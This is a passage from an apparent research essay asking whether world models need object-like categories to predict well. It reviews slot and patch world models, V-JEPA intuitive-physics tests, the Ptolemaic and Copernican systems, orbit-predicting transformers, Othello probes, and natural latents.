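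This calculation makes the whole-scene learner look worse than it is, because neural networks don't store a separate entry for every scene. If LeWorldModel stored scenes that way, it could hardly predict anything. But other evidence supports the argument. *Event-Conditioned Diagnostics of Kinematic, Contact, and Object-Permanence Structure* (Liu and Chen, 2026) cites studies in which object structure improved long-range prediction and generalization.

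In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued against such designs. He had seen researchers repeatedly build their own understanding of a problem into their programs, but general methods based on search and learning overtook these programs as computers became faster. He argued that the world is endlessly complex, so researchers should stop building in "simple ways to think about space, objects, multiple agents, or symmetries" and build in only methods that can discover such things.

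The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *A Better Lesson*, replied that general methods still require human ingenuity, but in other places. LeWorldModel is a fair example. Its designers built in the assumption that encodings should follow a normal distribution, though they didn't build in objects. They think this assumption may explain why the model did worse than its rivals on their simplest task, in which a dot moves between two rooms and a few numbers would describe the whole scene.

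Sutton's argument is also about the long run, so even if he is right, slots may be useful for years before a general method outperforms them.

Another objection is that the amount of computation grows with the number of pairs of objects. Three objects form 3 pairs, but 300 form 44,850. Even if all the pairs follow one rule, the model has to check each pair at every step. Jaber and Jaber (2026) calculate in *HCLSM* that 64 slots would need 4 gigabytes of memory for the pairs alone, unless the computer processed them in batches.

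Comparing slots in pairs is a disadvantage only relative to using a single vector, since DINO-WM also compares its 196 parts in pairs. Nam and colleagues' model uses four slots and two more vectors, one for the action and one for the disc's own position and speed. Together these six vectors contain 768 numbers, about 1% of the 75,264 in DINO-WM's grid. Planning 50 PushT attempts took 673 seconds with the slots and 5,763 seconds with the grid.

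Some scenes have no obvious division into objects. Zhou and colleagues tested DINO-WM on a robot arm that rearranges a rope and on one that gathers scattered particles into a square. A pile of particles could count as one object or hundreds, and as with Putnam's three individuals, someone has to choose how to count. Water and smoke are even harder to divide into objects because their parts mix. A model that divides the image into a grid of patches, as DINO-WM does, doesn't require anyone to choose what counts as an object.

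The designers of a slot model usually fix the number of slots in advance, and the slots can end up not matching the objects a person would pick out. Jaber and Jaber gave their model 32 slots for a PushT scene with three objects, and it split each object among about ten slots. In another experiment, a robot arm and its shadow ended up in one slot. People would call them two things, but combining them does little harm to prediction because the shadow moves whenever the arm does.

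### Do better slots lead to better plans?

In *Better Slots, Better Worlds*, Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues (2026) tested whether a clean division into objects makes a world model more useful. They saved copies of the slot encoder SlotContrast at different points in its training, with slots ranging from blurred to well separated. They then trained the same kind of dynamics module on each copy and used the same planner throughout.

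Planning success on PushT rose with slot quality. It had a correlation of 0.96 with how well the encoder put different objects into different slots, and 0.94 with how closely each slot's area overlapped with a real object. The benefit of better slots levelled off once the slots were good.

On OGBench-Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube, it levelled off much sooner. Nazirjonov and colleagues attribute this to the quality measures, which depend mostly on the large arm and hardly at all on the small cube. The task is also easy, since random actions succeed 48% of the time, compared with 2% on PushT.

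The correlation of 0.96 doesn't prove that separating the objects improves planning. A copy from later in training may also record each object's position and angle more precisely, which would improve planning even if the slots overlapped.

The researchers also compared SlotContrast with VideoSAUR, the encoder that Nam and colleagues used for PushT. VideoSAUR's slots are poor, with objects split across several slots and mixed with the background. Yet Nam and colleagues had reported good planning with it. Their model had two aids: it received the disc's own position and speed, and its training included masking, which hides the recent history of some slots so that the dynamics module has to work it out from the others. Nazirjonov and colleagues tried every combination on PushT. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded:

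| Encoder | Disc's position and speed supplied? | No slots masked | One masked | Two masked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SlotContrast | No | 84.7 | 72.0 | 34.0 |
| SlotContrast | Yes | 85.3 | 82.7 | 82.7 |
| VideoSAUR | No | 74.7 | 52.0 | 49.3 |
| VideoSAUR | Yes | 73.3 | 85.3 | 83.3 |

Without either aid, the model succeeded 84.7% of the time with the well-separated slots and 74.7% with the poor ones. With both aids, it reached 85.3% with the poor slots. Nazirjonov and colleagues conclude the aids only compensate for weak slots. Masking never helped the good encoder, and it helped the weak one only when the model also received the disc's position and speed. The researchers suspect the model used this information as a shortcut instead of learning how the objects affect each other.

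Each figure averages three training runs of 50 goals each, so 84.7% and 74.7% correspond to 127 and 112 successes out of 150. The difference is probably real, but its size is uncertain. SlotContrast also used DINOv3, a newer version of the image encoder, which may account for some of its lead.

The researchers then changed one feature of the scene at a time, without retraining the models. When they changed the colours of objects in PushT, the slot model kept the highest success rate, DINO-WM's fell moderately, and LeWorldModel's collapsed, even though LeWorldModel had shown low surprise at a sudden change of colour. All three models did poorly with a new background colour, and LeWorldModel did worst. On OGBench-Cube, the slot model and DINO-WM stayed close to their usual success rates under every change. LeWorldModel did fairly well when the cube or arm changed, but a new background colour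 or camera angle lowered its success rate to near the 48% that random actions achieve.

Dividing scenes into objects can't explain most of this pattern, because DINO-WM has no slots. DINO-WM and the slot model both use an image encoder trained on a huge variety of pictures, while LeWorldModel learned only from the training scenes. Nazirjonov and colleagues also think the pretrained features are the main source of robustness to changes in appearance.

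All three models failed when the disc or the block had a new shape. A square block turns differently from a T-shaped one when pushed at a corner, and none of the models had learned how shape affects motion. A slot can separate a new block from its background, but the model must still learn how that block moves when pushed.

The tests never changed the number of objects or combined familiar objects in new ways. If the argument for slots is right, slots should help most in those cases.

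### Planning success and prediction error

Nazirjonov and colleagues measured planning rather than prediction error, and a model can improve planning without predicting more accurately. The planner searches for actions whose predicted result is close to the goal, so its success also depends on how the model measures closeness. DINO-WM averages the differences between the predicted result and the goal over 196 patches. If those differences are similar in size, a block that covers ten patches contributes about 5% of the average. A model with four slots averages over the slots instead, so the block contributes about 25% however small it is. Slots may therefore give the block more weight in planning even if they don't improve forecasts of its motion. As with Miller's velocities, the result depends on which quantities are scored.

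Comparing the models' own prediction errors wouldn't solve this problem, because each model predicts its own encodings. In Jaber and Jaber's comparison on PushT, their model's prediction error was 0.008 when training forced the slots to cover different regions of the picture, and 0.002 when it didn't. This fourfold difference doesn't show that dividing the scene made prediction worse, because the two versions had learned different encodings. Jaber and Jaber explain that scene information is easier to predict when it is spread across all the slots. The evidence is also limited, since two of the four training runs failed for numerical reasons.

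A fair test would compare every model's log loss on the same forecast, such as the block's position one second later. Zhou and colleagues came closer to this by converting predictions back into pictures. On their hardest tasks, DINO-WM's pictures scored 56% better on a measure of visual similarity than those of the best earlier method, but the researchers did not compare DINO-WM with a slot model.

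The correct answer to a question about what will happen next also doesn't depend on a model's encoding. Nam and colleagues used CLEVRER, a set of synthetic videos of objects moving and colliding. Their model took 128 frames as input and predicted the next 32, and a separate network used the predicted slots to answer questions. With masking, accuracy rose from 75.0% to 86.9% on questions about future events. It rose from 47.7% to 68.8% on counterfactual questions, such as what would have happened without a certain object.

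An object's own past usually predicts its next position quite well, so without masking, a model can do well in training while ignoring collisions. When a ball's recent path is masked, the model has to infer that path from other evidence, such as a nearby cube that suddenly changed direction. Nam and colleagues prove that a predictor has a higher expected error than necessary if it ignores any object that helps to locate the hidden one. They call their method causal but don't claim that it identifies true causes.

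With a different slot encoder, SAVi, hiding up to two objects raised accuracy on the predictive questions from 70.5% to 77.3%, but hiding up to four lowered it to 59.9%. The right number of objects to hide therefore depends on the encoder.

These experiments show that slots alone are not enough for accurate prediction, since every model in the CLEVRER comparison used them. The experiments can't show whether slots are better than a grid or a single vector, because the network that answered the questions accepted only slots as input.

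Nam and colleagues compared slots with a grid on PushT. DINO-WM, which uses a grid of patches, succeeded 91.3% of the time. When they replaced the patches with slots and changed nothing else, success fell to 60.7%. A different way of training the dynamics module raised it to 76.0%, and masking raised it to 88.7%. The network calculates the slots from the patches, so the slots are a coarsening and can't contain any information that the patches lack. With better training, the slots still recovered nearly all of the drop in success rate while using about 1% as many numbers as the patches.

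### Learning the slots and the dynamics together

In these slot models, the encoder learns to find objects before the dynamics module learns how they move. Donninelli and Panizon (2026), in *GOLeWM*, train both at once from pixels, without a pretrained encoder and without reconstructing pictures. Their model divides each frame into slots and then also combines the slots into a single vector, like LeWorldModel's. One dynamics module predicts the next slots, and another predicts the next vector. The planner can use either one, which allows a comparison within the same trained model. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded on four tasks, including Reacher, in which a jointed arm has to match a target pose:

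| Task | LeWorldModel | DINO-WM | GOLeWM, planning with its single vector | GOLeWM, planning with its slots |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two-Room | 84.3 | 100.0 | 89.8 | 99.8 |
| Reacher | 82.7 | 79.0 | 83.0 | 83.6 |
| PushT | 84.7 | 74.0 | 88.1 | 96.1 |
| OGBench-Cube | 67.3 | 86.0 | 71.3 | 92.0 |
| Average | 79.8 | 84.8 | 83.1 | 92.9 |

The scores for LeWorldModel and DINO-WM come from earlier work with matching evaluation settings. Setup details can matter as much as the choice between slots and patches. DINO-WM scored 74.0% on PushT in this comparison, without information about the disc's position and speed, but 91.3% in Nam and colleagues' experiment, which provided that information.

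The comparison between the last two columns is more informative because the slots and the single vector came from the same encoder, so a better encoder does not explain the gain. Planning with slots raised average success by 9.8 percentage points, with the largest gain on OGBench-Cube and almost none on Reacher, where only the arm moves.

It is still unclear whether the slots predicted more accurately or only gave the planner a better measure of distance. In one PushT model, the disc and block slots accounted for 95.9% of the slots' total variation, and the background slot for less than 0.01%. The distance between two sets of slots therefore depended almost entirely on the objects that matter for the task. The single vector had to vary about equally in many directions, so less important differences could affect its distances more.

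Donninelli and Panizon also trained a version of the model whose slots had to reconstruct the picture instead of contributing to the single vector. It averaged only 82.3%, and scored 63.9% on OGBench-Cube. Slots therefore don't guarantee good planning, even when the model divides the picture into slots in the same way.

Keeping the slots separate also mattered less here than Nazirjonov and colleagues' correlation might suggest. When Donninelli and Panizon removed the part of the training that keeps each slot on similar visual content, the slots overlapped more, but success on PushT fell only from 98.3% to 97.0%, with each version trained once. This may just be the levelling-off that Nazirjonov and colleagues observed. Even in the full model, the slots were not entirely separate, since a linear formula could estimate the block's position from the disc's slot with a correlation of 0.87.

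### Learning about objects from video

Developmental psychologists such as Elizabeth Spelke have argued that people have innate or very early systems for representing objects, called core knowledge. Infants look longer at a scene in which an object seems to vanish than at a similar one in which it doesn't. If machines also needed such a system, designers would have to build it in.

Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, tested this with V-JEPA, a video model that has no slots. V-JEPA is trained to predict its own encoding of a hidden part of a video. The researchers showed it pairs of videos, one possible and one physically impossible, that differed in one respect, such as whether a ball that rolled behind a screen came out again. The model passed a pair if its prediction error was higher for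 the impossible video, so random guessing would pass 50% of pairs.

V-JEPA chose correctly in 98% of pairs on the IntPhys benchmark, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel. Untrained networks and a model that predicts pixels scored near chance. Even a version of V-JEPA trained on only 128 hours of different videos was right more than 70% of the time on every property in IntPhys. The scores are somewhat inflated, because Garrido and colleagues chose the number of preceding frames that worked best for each property and model.

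The results varied a lot by property. For object permanence on IntPhys, smaller V-JEPA models averaged 85.7%, compared with 51.4% for untrained networks. On GRASP, they scored 98.1% on whether objects need support. But they were not significantly better than untrained networks at detecting impossible collisions or solid objects passing through each other.

These failures involve interactions between objects, where slots are supposed to help most. Garrido and colleagues suggest other explanations, including that collisions are rare in the training videos and that the model sees only a few seconds at a time. They did not train a slot model on the same videos, so the experiment doesn't show whether slots would have helped.

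Liu and Chen supplied the objects and left their networks to learn the physics. The networks received the states of objects, such as position and velocity, over eight frames and predicted the next eight. They did not receive collision labels, which the researchers used only for analysis. The researchers found a pattern in the networks' internal activity that correlated with contact, and suppressing it made predictions around collisions worse. The evidence for a similar pattern for hidden objects was less clear. So although the designers supplied the objects, they didn't have to build in a category of contact as well.

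V-JEPA and LeWorldModel both learned that things persist or move continuously, although neither has slots. This is evidence that designers don't have to build in objects. Even slot models learn part of their categories. Their designers set the number of things in a scene, but training determines what those things are, so an arm and its shadow can end up in the same slot.

The experiments better support a modest version of the accuracy view, in which slots are one useful format among several. For small scenes with a few solid objects, slots can match a grid of patches with far less computation, and GOLeWM planned better with slots than with a single vector. But the grid contains all the information in the slots, so a forecaster with enough data and computing time should be able to predict at least as well from the grid.

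## Can a model predict well without the right physical concepts?

Astronomers predicted the positions of the planets for well over a thousand years without a concept of gravitational force. In the second century, Ptolemy placed the Earth at rest at the centre of the universe. In his system, each planet moves around a small circle, called an epicycle, while the centre of that circle moves around the Earth on a larger one. In 1543, Copernicus put the Sun at the centre and treated the Earth as a planet.

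The change from Ptolemy's categories to Copernicus's did almost nothing for accuracy. In *"Crisis" versus Aesthetic in the Copernican Revolution*, Gingerich (1975) compared sixteenth-century predictions with modern calculations of the planets' positions and found errors of about the same size before and after Copernicus. For Mars, the errors in both systems sometimes reached about 5 degrees, ten times the width of the full Moon. Copernicus also needed more circles than Ptolemy, 18 rather than 15, to give the longitudes of the Sun, Moon and planets.

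Tycho Brahe, the best observer of the time, checked the Ptolemaic and Copernican systems against the sky for almost forty years. Inference's *Ptolemy versus Copernicus* collects his comparisons. The Ptolemaic predictions were usually closer for the Sun, and the Copernican ones for Jupiter. For Mars, which system was closer depended on the date. On 6 June 1591, the Ptolemaic prediction was off by more than 4 degrees and the Copernican one by 8 minutes of arc (a minute is a sixtieth of a degree). On 12 October 1595, the Ptolemaic prediction was off by 1.5 minutes and the Copernican one by nearly 2 degrees.

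The two systems have similar errors because they have similar geometry. To get from the Earth to Mars, one can go from the Earth to the Sun and then from the Sun to Mars. Copernicus's two orbits describe those steps, and Ptolemy's two circles describe them in the opposite order, which doesn't affect where one ends up. Copernicus also carried over a mistake from Ptolemy. Ptolemy had Mars move around its epicycle at a constant speed, so Copernicus had the Earth move around the Sun at a constant speed.

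Kepler corrected this mistake, as Gingerich explains in *The great Martian catastrophe and how Kepler fixed it* (2011). Kepler believed that the Sun drives the planets, so he expected the Earth to speed up as it gets closer to the Sun, as the other planets do. To give the Earth a varying speed, he had to move the centre of its orbit, which cut the largest errors for Mars from nearly 5 degrees to about half a degree. Replacing the circular orbits with ellipses then cut them to about 2 arcminutes, roughly the size of Tycho's observational errors.

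Better accuracy didn't strictly require the new concepts. Kepler tried other ovals that would have fitted the observations equally well, and his correspondent David Fabricius matched them with a set of circles. *Epicycles, eccentrics, and ellipses* (Gearhart, 1985) calculates that circular models with one or two extra epicycles could have been accurate enough for Tycho's data. A Ptolemaic astronomer could also have let the speed on the epicycle vary. But Kepler was the one who looked for the error in the Earth's orbit, and he did so because he was thinking about physical causes.

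The Ptolemaic and Copernican systems disagreed about how close Mars comes to the Earth, which the tables of positions left out. In Ptolemy's system, Mars is never closer to the Earth than the Sun is, whereas in Copernicus's it comes to about half the Sun's distance. Tycho tried to measure the distance to Mars in the 1580s, but nobody could have done it with the naked eye. A version of Copernicus's system that kept its distances but held the Earth stationary would have given the same distance for Mars as his. Tycho proposed such a system, with the planets circling the Sun while the Sun circles the Earth.

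### A network that predicts orbits

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues asked whether a neural network that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's law of gravity. They simulated ten million solar systems with up to ten planets each, and recorded the positions of the star and planets every week or every six months. They trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, to predict the next position. The transformer had 109 million adjustable parameters and trained on 20 billion tokens.

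The network made almost perfect predictions for new solar systems, with an *R*² above 0.9999. When it predicted a hundred steps ahead, its mean squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that each planet stays where it is.

The researchers then trained the network further to give the force on a planet. By Newton's law, the force between a planet of mass *m*₁ and a star of mass *m*₂ at a distance *r* is

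$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

The researchers first gave the network 1% of the true forces in our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. Next they trained it to predict the strength of the force in about 10,000 simulated systems, and used a program to search for a short formula that would reproduce its answers. Searches on five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. In one, the force depended only on the cosine of the cosine of 2.19*m*₁. Another contained the sine of *r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁. When they replaced the network with a simple method that looked up the most similar cases by their true masses and distances, the search found Newton's law in all five samples.

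The poor force predictions are stronger evidence than the five formulas. The formulas don't show that the network contains five laws, because all the samples came from one fine-tuned network, and a search for short formulas can easily give unstable results when no short formula fits.

The comparison also favored the lookup method, because it received the masses. A planet's orbit hardly depends on its own mass, just as a heavy stone and a light one fall together, so the positions aren't enough to determine how strong the force on the planet is. Vafa and colleagues partly made up for this by giving the network two true forces from every system in the test. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motions are in principle enough to determine both masses. This network's answers still implied a wrong law, with force proportional to *m*₁/*e*ʳ, so missing information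 can't fully explain the error.

In a smaller test, the researchers gave three leading language models of mid-2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) a planet's positions at 450 moments and the strength of the force at ten of them, without saying that the ten values were forces. Most of the models' predictions for the other moments were poor. These models were trained on a great deal of text about gravity, so a system may have a concept but not apply it when a question doesn't name it.

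This failure doesn't make the orbit network's forecasts of positions less accurate, because it was on a different task, which the network had to learn from limited examples. A defender of the expression view can fairly say that the experiment found no loss of accuracy on the task the network was trained for. A defender of the accuracy view can reply that people build general models to use them on new tasks, and that a network that had learned masses and distances would have needed very few examples to learn the force.

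### Bins, ellipses and forces

Vafa and colleagues divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins so that the network could treat positions as tokens. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, think this was part of the problem. Each bin starts out as its own random list of 768 numbers, so the network has to learn from examples which bins are close together, such as 3,500 and 3,501.

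When Liu and colleagues examined the trained network, a linear formula could recover the coordinates from these lists with an *R*² of only 0.86. Points on a circular orbit turned into four fuzzy clouds. A network that hasn't worked out where the bins are will have trouble calculating the distances in Newton's law. (The positions might be stored in a way that a linear formula can't read.)

In a simpler setting, where networks learned to continue a wave, the researchers measured how the quality of this map depends on the number of training tokens *D* and the number of bins *V*:

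$$1 - R^2 \approx 0.52\,D^{-1.15}\,V^{1.33}$$

By this formula, doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good. But with very few bins, the positions are too coarse for accurate prediction.

Giving the network plain coordinates removes the need to learn a map. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found it worked less well than bins. Liu and colleagues found the same when they trained a network on plain coordinates with a lot of data and no other changes. The network uses each prediction as the input for the next, so small errors built up until the predicted planets fell into the Sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the input positions during training taught the network to cope with such errors. With the best amount of noise, plain coordinates gave more accurate forecasts than the best number of bins at every amount of data tested.

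Here the form of the input affects accuracy on the original question. Bins lose some detail and the two kinds of network learned from different penalties, so this isn't a pure recoding. But it shows how much a comparison can depend on training, since without the noise the bins would sometimes have looked like the better categories.

Plain coordinates still didn't lead the network to forces. For this, Liu and colleagues had to restrict how many past positions the network could use. Over a short time step Δ*t*, Newton's theory gives approximately

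$$\mathbf{r}_{n+1} \approx 2\mathbf{r}_n - \mathbf{r}_{n-1} + (\Delta t)^2\,\mathbf{a}_n$$

where **r**ₙ is the planet's present position and **a**ₙ is its acceleration due to gravity. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last term bends it towards the Sun. Two positions are therefore enough to predict the next one, provided the forecaster knows the acceleration. Someone with a hundred positions can instead fit an ellipse to them, as Kepler did, and follow the curve.

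The researchers trained networks with both amounts of context and tested which quantities a linear formula could recover from their internal activity:

| | Two past positions | A hundred past positions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Force (*R*²) | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| Size and shape of the ellipse (*R*²) | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |
| Error when forecasting positions | higher | lower |

The network with the more Newtonian categories predicted less accurately. Liu and colleagues explain that fitting an ellipse is less sensitive to noise. In the equation above, if the two positions have independent errors of typical size 1, the straight-line part alone has an error of √(2² + 1²), or about 2.2. Fitting an ellipse to a hundred positions averages out many such errors.

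They speculate that a force-based network would do better in situations unlike its training, but they didn't test this. History gives the idea some support. Newton's theory covers the planets' pull on each other, which Kepler's ellipses leave out, and in 1846 astronomers used it to find Neptune. A comet that passes the Sun once and never returns doesn't follow an ellipse, so a network that only fits ellipses should mispredict its path.

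However, the Sun's pull was the same in all of Liu and colleagues' simulations, so a network given two positions could learn how strongly that Sun pulls at each distance. It would predict too little bending around a heavier star, whose mass can't be worked out from two positions. The network given a hundred positions could in principle infer the stronger pull from how fast the planet moves around its ellipse. The star's mass did vary in Vafa and colleagues' simulations, so cutting the context to two positions would probably have made their network's forecasts much worse.

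### Testing a network by what it learns next

The studies of forces require researchers to know which quantity to look for. Vafa and colleagues also devised a more general test, the inductive bias probe. They start from the no-free-lunch theorem, which implies that every learner suits some tasks better than others. If a network has learned a particular world model, it should be suited to tasks whose answers depend only on the state of that world.

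Suppose a counter starts at the first of five positions in a row, and the network reads a list of moves. "Right, right, left" and "right" both leave the counter at position 2. The researchers give every position a random label, 0 or 1, fine-tune the network on 100 labelled lists of moves, and then ask it to label new lists. They repeat this with 100 random labellings. They check whether the network bases its labels on the counter's final position, not whether the labels are correct, because many answers would be reasonable for a position that didn't appear in the examples.

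Write φ(*x*) for the state that an input *x* leads to, and *m*<sub>D</sub>(*x*) for the network's prediction after it has learned from the dataset *D*. The two measures are

$$\text{R-IB} = P\big(m_D(x) = m_D(x') \mid \phi(x) = \phi(x')\big)$$
$$\text{D-IB} = 1 - P\big(m_D(x) = m_D(x') \mid \phi(x) \neq \phi(x')\big)$$

R-IB is high if the network gives the same answer for the same state, and D-IB is high if it gives different answers for different states. A network that always answers 0 has a perfect R-IB and the worst possible D-IB, so neither score is enough by itself. Two different states get the same random label half the time, so the researchers rescale the scores so that a network that uses the state perfectly scores 1 and an uninformative one scores 0.

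Both measures depend only on which inputs lead to the same state, so renaming or renumbering the five positions wouldn't change the scores. The probe therefore can't detect an invertible recoding of the states, which makes it a good test of whether a network makes the right distinctions, however it represents them.

With five positions, every network always made legal moves, but their biases differed. An LSTM, an older kind of network that reads one move at a time and updates a running summary, scored 0.78 on R-IB and 0.92 on D-IB, while the transformer scored 0.48 and 0.68. The orbit network also did poorly on a version of the probe for continuous quantities. After learning simple functions of the planets' masses, positions and velocities, it often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar states.

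### Othello networks

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour. Vafa and colleagues trained five kinds of network on 20 million games, giving them only each game's list of moves. After training, each network's top choice of next move was legal more than 99% of the time.

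The researchers then applied the probe, with the whole board as the state. They also fine-tuned the networks on new questions about the board, such as whether it held more black discs or more white ones. The table gives the accuracy on that question, and for comparison the accuracy of the same kind of network without the training on games:

| Network | R-IB | D-IB | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy without game training (%) |
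| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RNN | 0.63 | 0.80 | 79.2 | 75.5 |
| LSTM | 0.56 | 0.61 | 90.1 | 78.6 |
| Transformer | 0.70 | 0.62 | 95.6 | 75.4 |
| Mamba | 0.68 | 0.73 | 93.7 | 81.6 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 97.0 | 82.1 |

Learning to predict moves clearly helped with the new question, so the networks had learned something useful about the board. But they didn't treat the board as the state. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to draw the board, the board it drew was often wrong but had exactly the same legal moves as the real one. The probe also showed that the networks were partly merging boards that allow the same next moves. The transformer's D-IB was 0.46 for pairs of different boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for pairs with different legal moves, and all five networks scored lower on the first kind of pair.

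A forecaster that kept only the list of legal moves would soon make mistakes, because two boards with the same legal moves now can have different ones a move later. Grouping boards by their legal moves therefore violates Kemeny and Snell's condition. A transformer avoids the problem by rereading all the earlier moves every time. A network like the LSTM can't do that, so it must keep the differences between boards in its summary of the game, even if it makes little use of them when it learns a new task.

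Vafa and colleagues report that networks with a better bias also did better on new questions, but their figures don't support this well. They combined their two measures of bias into R-IB/(1 − D-IB), which is higher for a better bias, and found correlations from 0.46 to 0.97 with the results on three questions. They didn't publish whether these correlations were positive or negative. Recalculating them from the scores of all ten networks, with and without game training, gives −0.48, −0.65 and −0.96 for accuracy, so networks with a better combined score tended to be less accurate.

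One network, the RNN without game training, has a lot of influence here. Its D-IB of 0.99 gives it a combined score of about 23, while no other network reaches 5. The two measures also correlate with accuracy in opposite directions on the question about black and white discs, at 0.53 for R-IB and −0.69 for D-IB. Treating the same board alike may therefore help with new questions, but this experiment doesn't show that telling different boards apart helps.

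### "Mine" and "yours"

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) found that a small network could recover the state of the board from the internal activity of a transformer trained on Othello, and that the transformer used this information to choose moves. A linear formula couldn't recover the board, which suggested that the transformer stored it in a complicated form.

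Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) showed in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that the difficulty came from the categories used to describe the board. Using the same transformer, they found linear formulas that could tell with up to 99.6% accuracy whether each square was empty, held a disc of the player about to move, or held one of the opponent's. When the categories were black, white and empty, linear formulas reached only about 75%, compared with 62% for always guessing the most common answer at that stage of the game. A small neural network reached 98.7% even with the black and white categories.

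For anyone who knows whose turn it is, describing discs as "mine" or "yours" gives the same information as describing them as black or white. A disc is black if it is "mine" and black is about to move, or if it is "yours" and white is about to move. No weighted sum can compute this relation, just as none can compute whether two coins differ. "Mine" and "yours" are also convenient because they make the rule for a legal move the same for both players.

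Nanda and colleagues also checked that the transformer uses this description. They added a vector to its internal activity to change a disc from "yours" to "mine", and counted how many of its predicted moves were wrong for the changed board. The transformer averaged 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 when they left the activity alone.

Not every network passes this check. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) trained a single-layer Othello transformer that played legal moves about 95% of the time. They could read the board from its activity with a linear formula, but changing that part of the activity didn't change its moves in the expected way. Liu and colleagues tested only whether they could read the force from their networks, so their results don't show whether the networks used it.

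Nanda and colleagues' transformer had learned the board, while those in Vafa and colleagues' study seemed to rely on something coarser. The networks differed in size and training, but the findings are compatible regardless, because a network may use the whole board to choose its moves and still rely on cruder features when it has to learn a new task from 100 examples. Even Nanda and colleagues' transformer seemed to have shortcuts. In the second half of a game, the researchers could often read the legal moves from an earlier layer than the one where they could read the complete board.

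### Same outputs, different internals

Two networks can give the same answer to every possible input and still respond differently to further training. For example, a network that multiplies its input by a weight of 2 and then by a weight of 3 makes the same predictions as one with weights of 20 and 0.3, because both multiply the input by 6.

Suppose both networks are then trained on one new example, with an input of 1 and a correct output of 7. Standard gradient training changes each weight by the error times the other weight times a step size. With a step size of 0.05, the first network's weights become 2.15 and 3.1, so its answer rises from 6 to 6.67. The second network's weights become 20.015 and 1.3, so its answer jumps to 26. The second network does better with a smaller step size. At 0.0025, its new answer is almost exactly 7, while the first network's is only 6.03.

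Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, studied larger networks of this type, with two layers of weights and no other operations. They worked out how much the weights can change without affecting the answers. If *W*₁ and *W*₂ are the tables of weights, the output for an input *x* is *W*₂*W*₁*x*. Replacing *W*₁ with *QW*₁ and *W*₂ with *W*₂*Q*⁻¹, for any invertible table *Q*, leaves the output unchanged, as in Huang's proof. The paper also describes less obvious changes that keep the answers right on the training data. The researchers could even arrange a network's internal activity into the shape of an elephant without affecting those answers.

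Their theorems show that such networks can be told apart by their resistance to noise in the weights, which requires internal activity that reflects the structure of the task. Low error on new data and resistance to noise in the input don't require this. If each weight in the small example shifts by a random amount with variance σ², the expected squared error is about (2² + 3²)σ² = 13σ² for the first network and (20² + 0.3²)σ² ≈ 400σ² for the second. Braun and colleagues prove that the networks least affected by such noise all have the same pattern of similarities between their internal responses to different inputs, and that the training data determine this pattern.

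Networks that give the same outputs on the training data can also differ on other inputs. If a corner pixel is black in every training image, its weights have no effect during training and could have any values. Two networks with different values for those weights would then respond differently to an image with a bright corner. Braun and colleagues changed weights that had no effect during training in networks that read handwritten digits. The networks did just as well on ordinary test images but became sensitive to noise.

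*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) argues that such internal differences may matter a great deal for learning. Kumar and colleagues compared two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes the coordinates of a pixel and gives its colour, so the picture shows all of the network's outputs. The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. Kumar and colleagues trained the second with ordinary gradient methods to reproduce the first network's picture.

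The pictures look identical, but the Picbreeder network does most of the calculation for the two sides of the skull jointly from an early stage. In the copy, the symmetry appears only at the output, after twelve layers of irregular patterns. When the researchers varied single weights, the Picbreeder skull opened its mouth or winked, while the copy's skull broke up into distorted shapes.

From this they propose that ordinary training tends to split one concept into several disconnected pieces and tangle it up with others. They hypothesize that this harms generalization, creativity and later learning. Varying one weight differs from training, which changes all the weights together to reduce the error. Picbreeder also made new pictures by randomly altering networks, so its users may have favoured networks in which small changes give sensible pictures.

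Kumar and colleagues look for signs of the same problem in language models. GPT-3, from 2020, correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, but said that 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese made 10 animals. It apparently didn't have one way of adding that worked for all kinds of objects. GPT-4 got such questions right. Kumar and colleagues point out that it may have learned a single method, or may have seen enough examples to get the right answer with several.

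## Do accurate predictors converge on the same categories?

If some categories lead to more accurate predictions, training should push different learners towards them, and systems that predict well should develop more similar internal representations. Training for accuracy would not favour one scheme over its recodings if categories only change how knowledge is expressed. Any agreement between learners would then need another explanation, such as similar data, architectures or training methods.

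Forecasters that predict a process as well as possible must all distinguish its causal states, so some agreement is unavoidable. Whether accurate systems also share latent variables, or agree on which things they represent as similar, is an open question.

### Latent variables that others must share

Quine pointed out that two theories can agree about every observation and still posit different things. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when this freedom disappears. Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, give the same probabilities to every combination of two observables, *X*₁ and *X*₂. Each explains the connection between the observables with a latent variable, *A* for Alice and *B* for Bob. Each latent explains the connection completely, so someone who knows its value learns nothing more about *X*₂ from *X*₁. For Bob, this means

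$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid B) = P(X_1 \mid B)\,P(X_2 \mid B)$$

and the same holds for Alice with *A*. Alice would like a guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent he uses. The theorem is that she has this guarantee exactly when *A* can also be worked out from *X*₁ alone and from *X*₂ alone. Wentworth and Lorell call such a latent natural.

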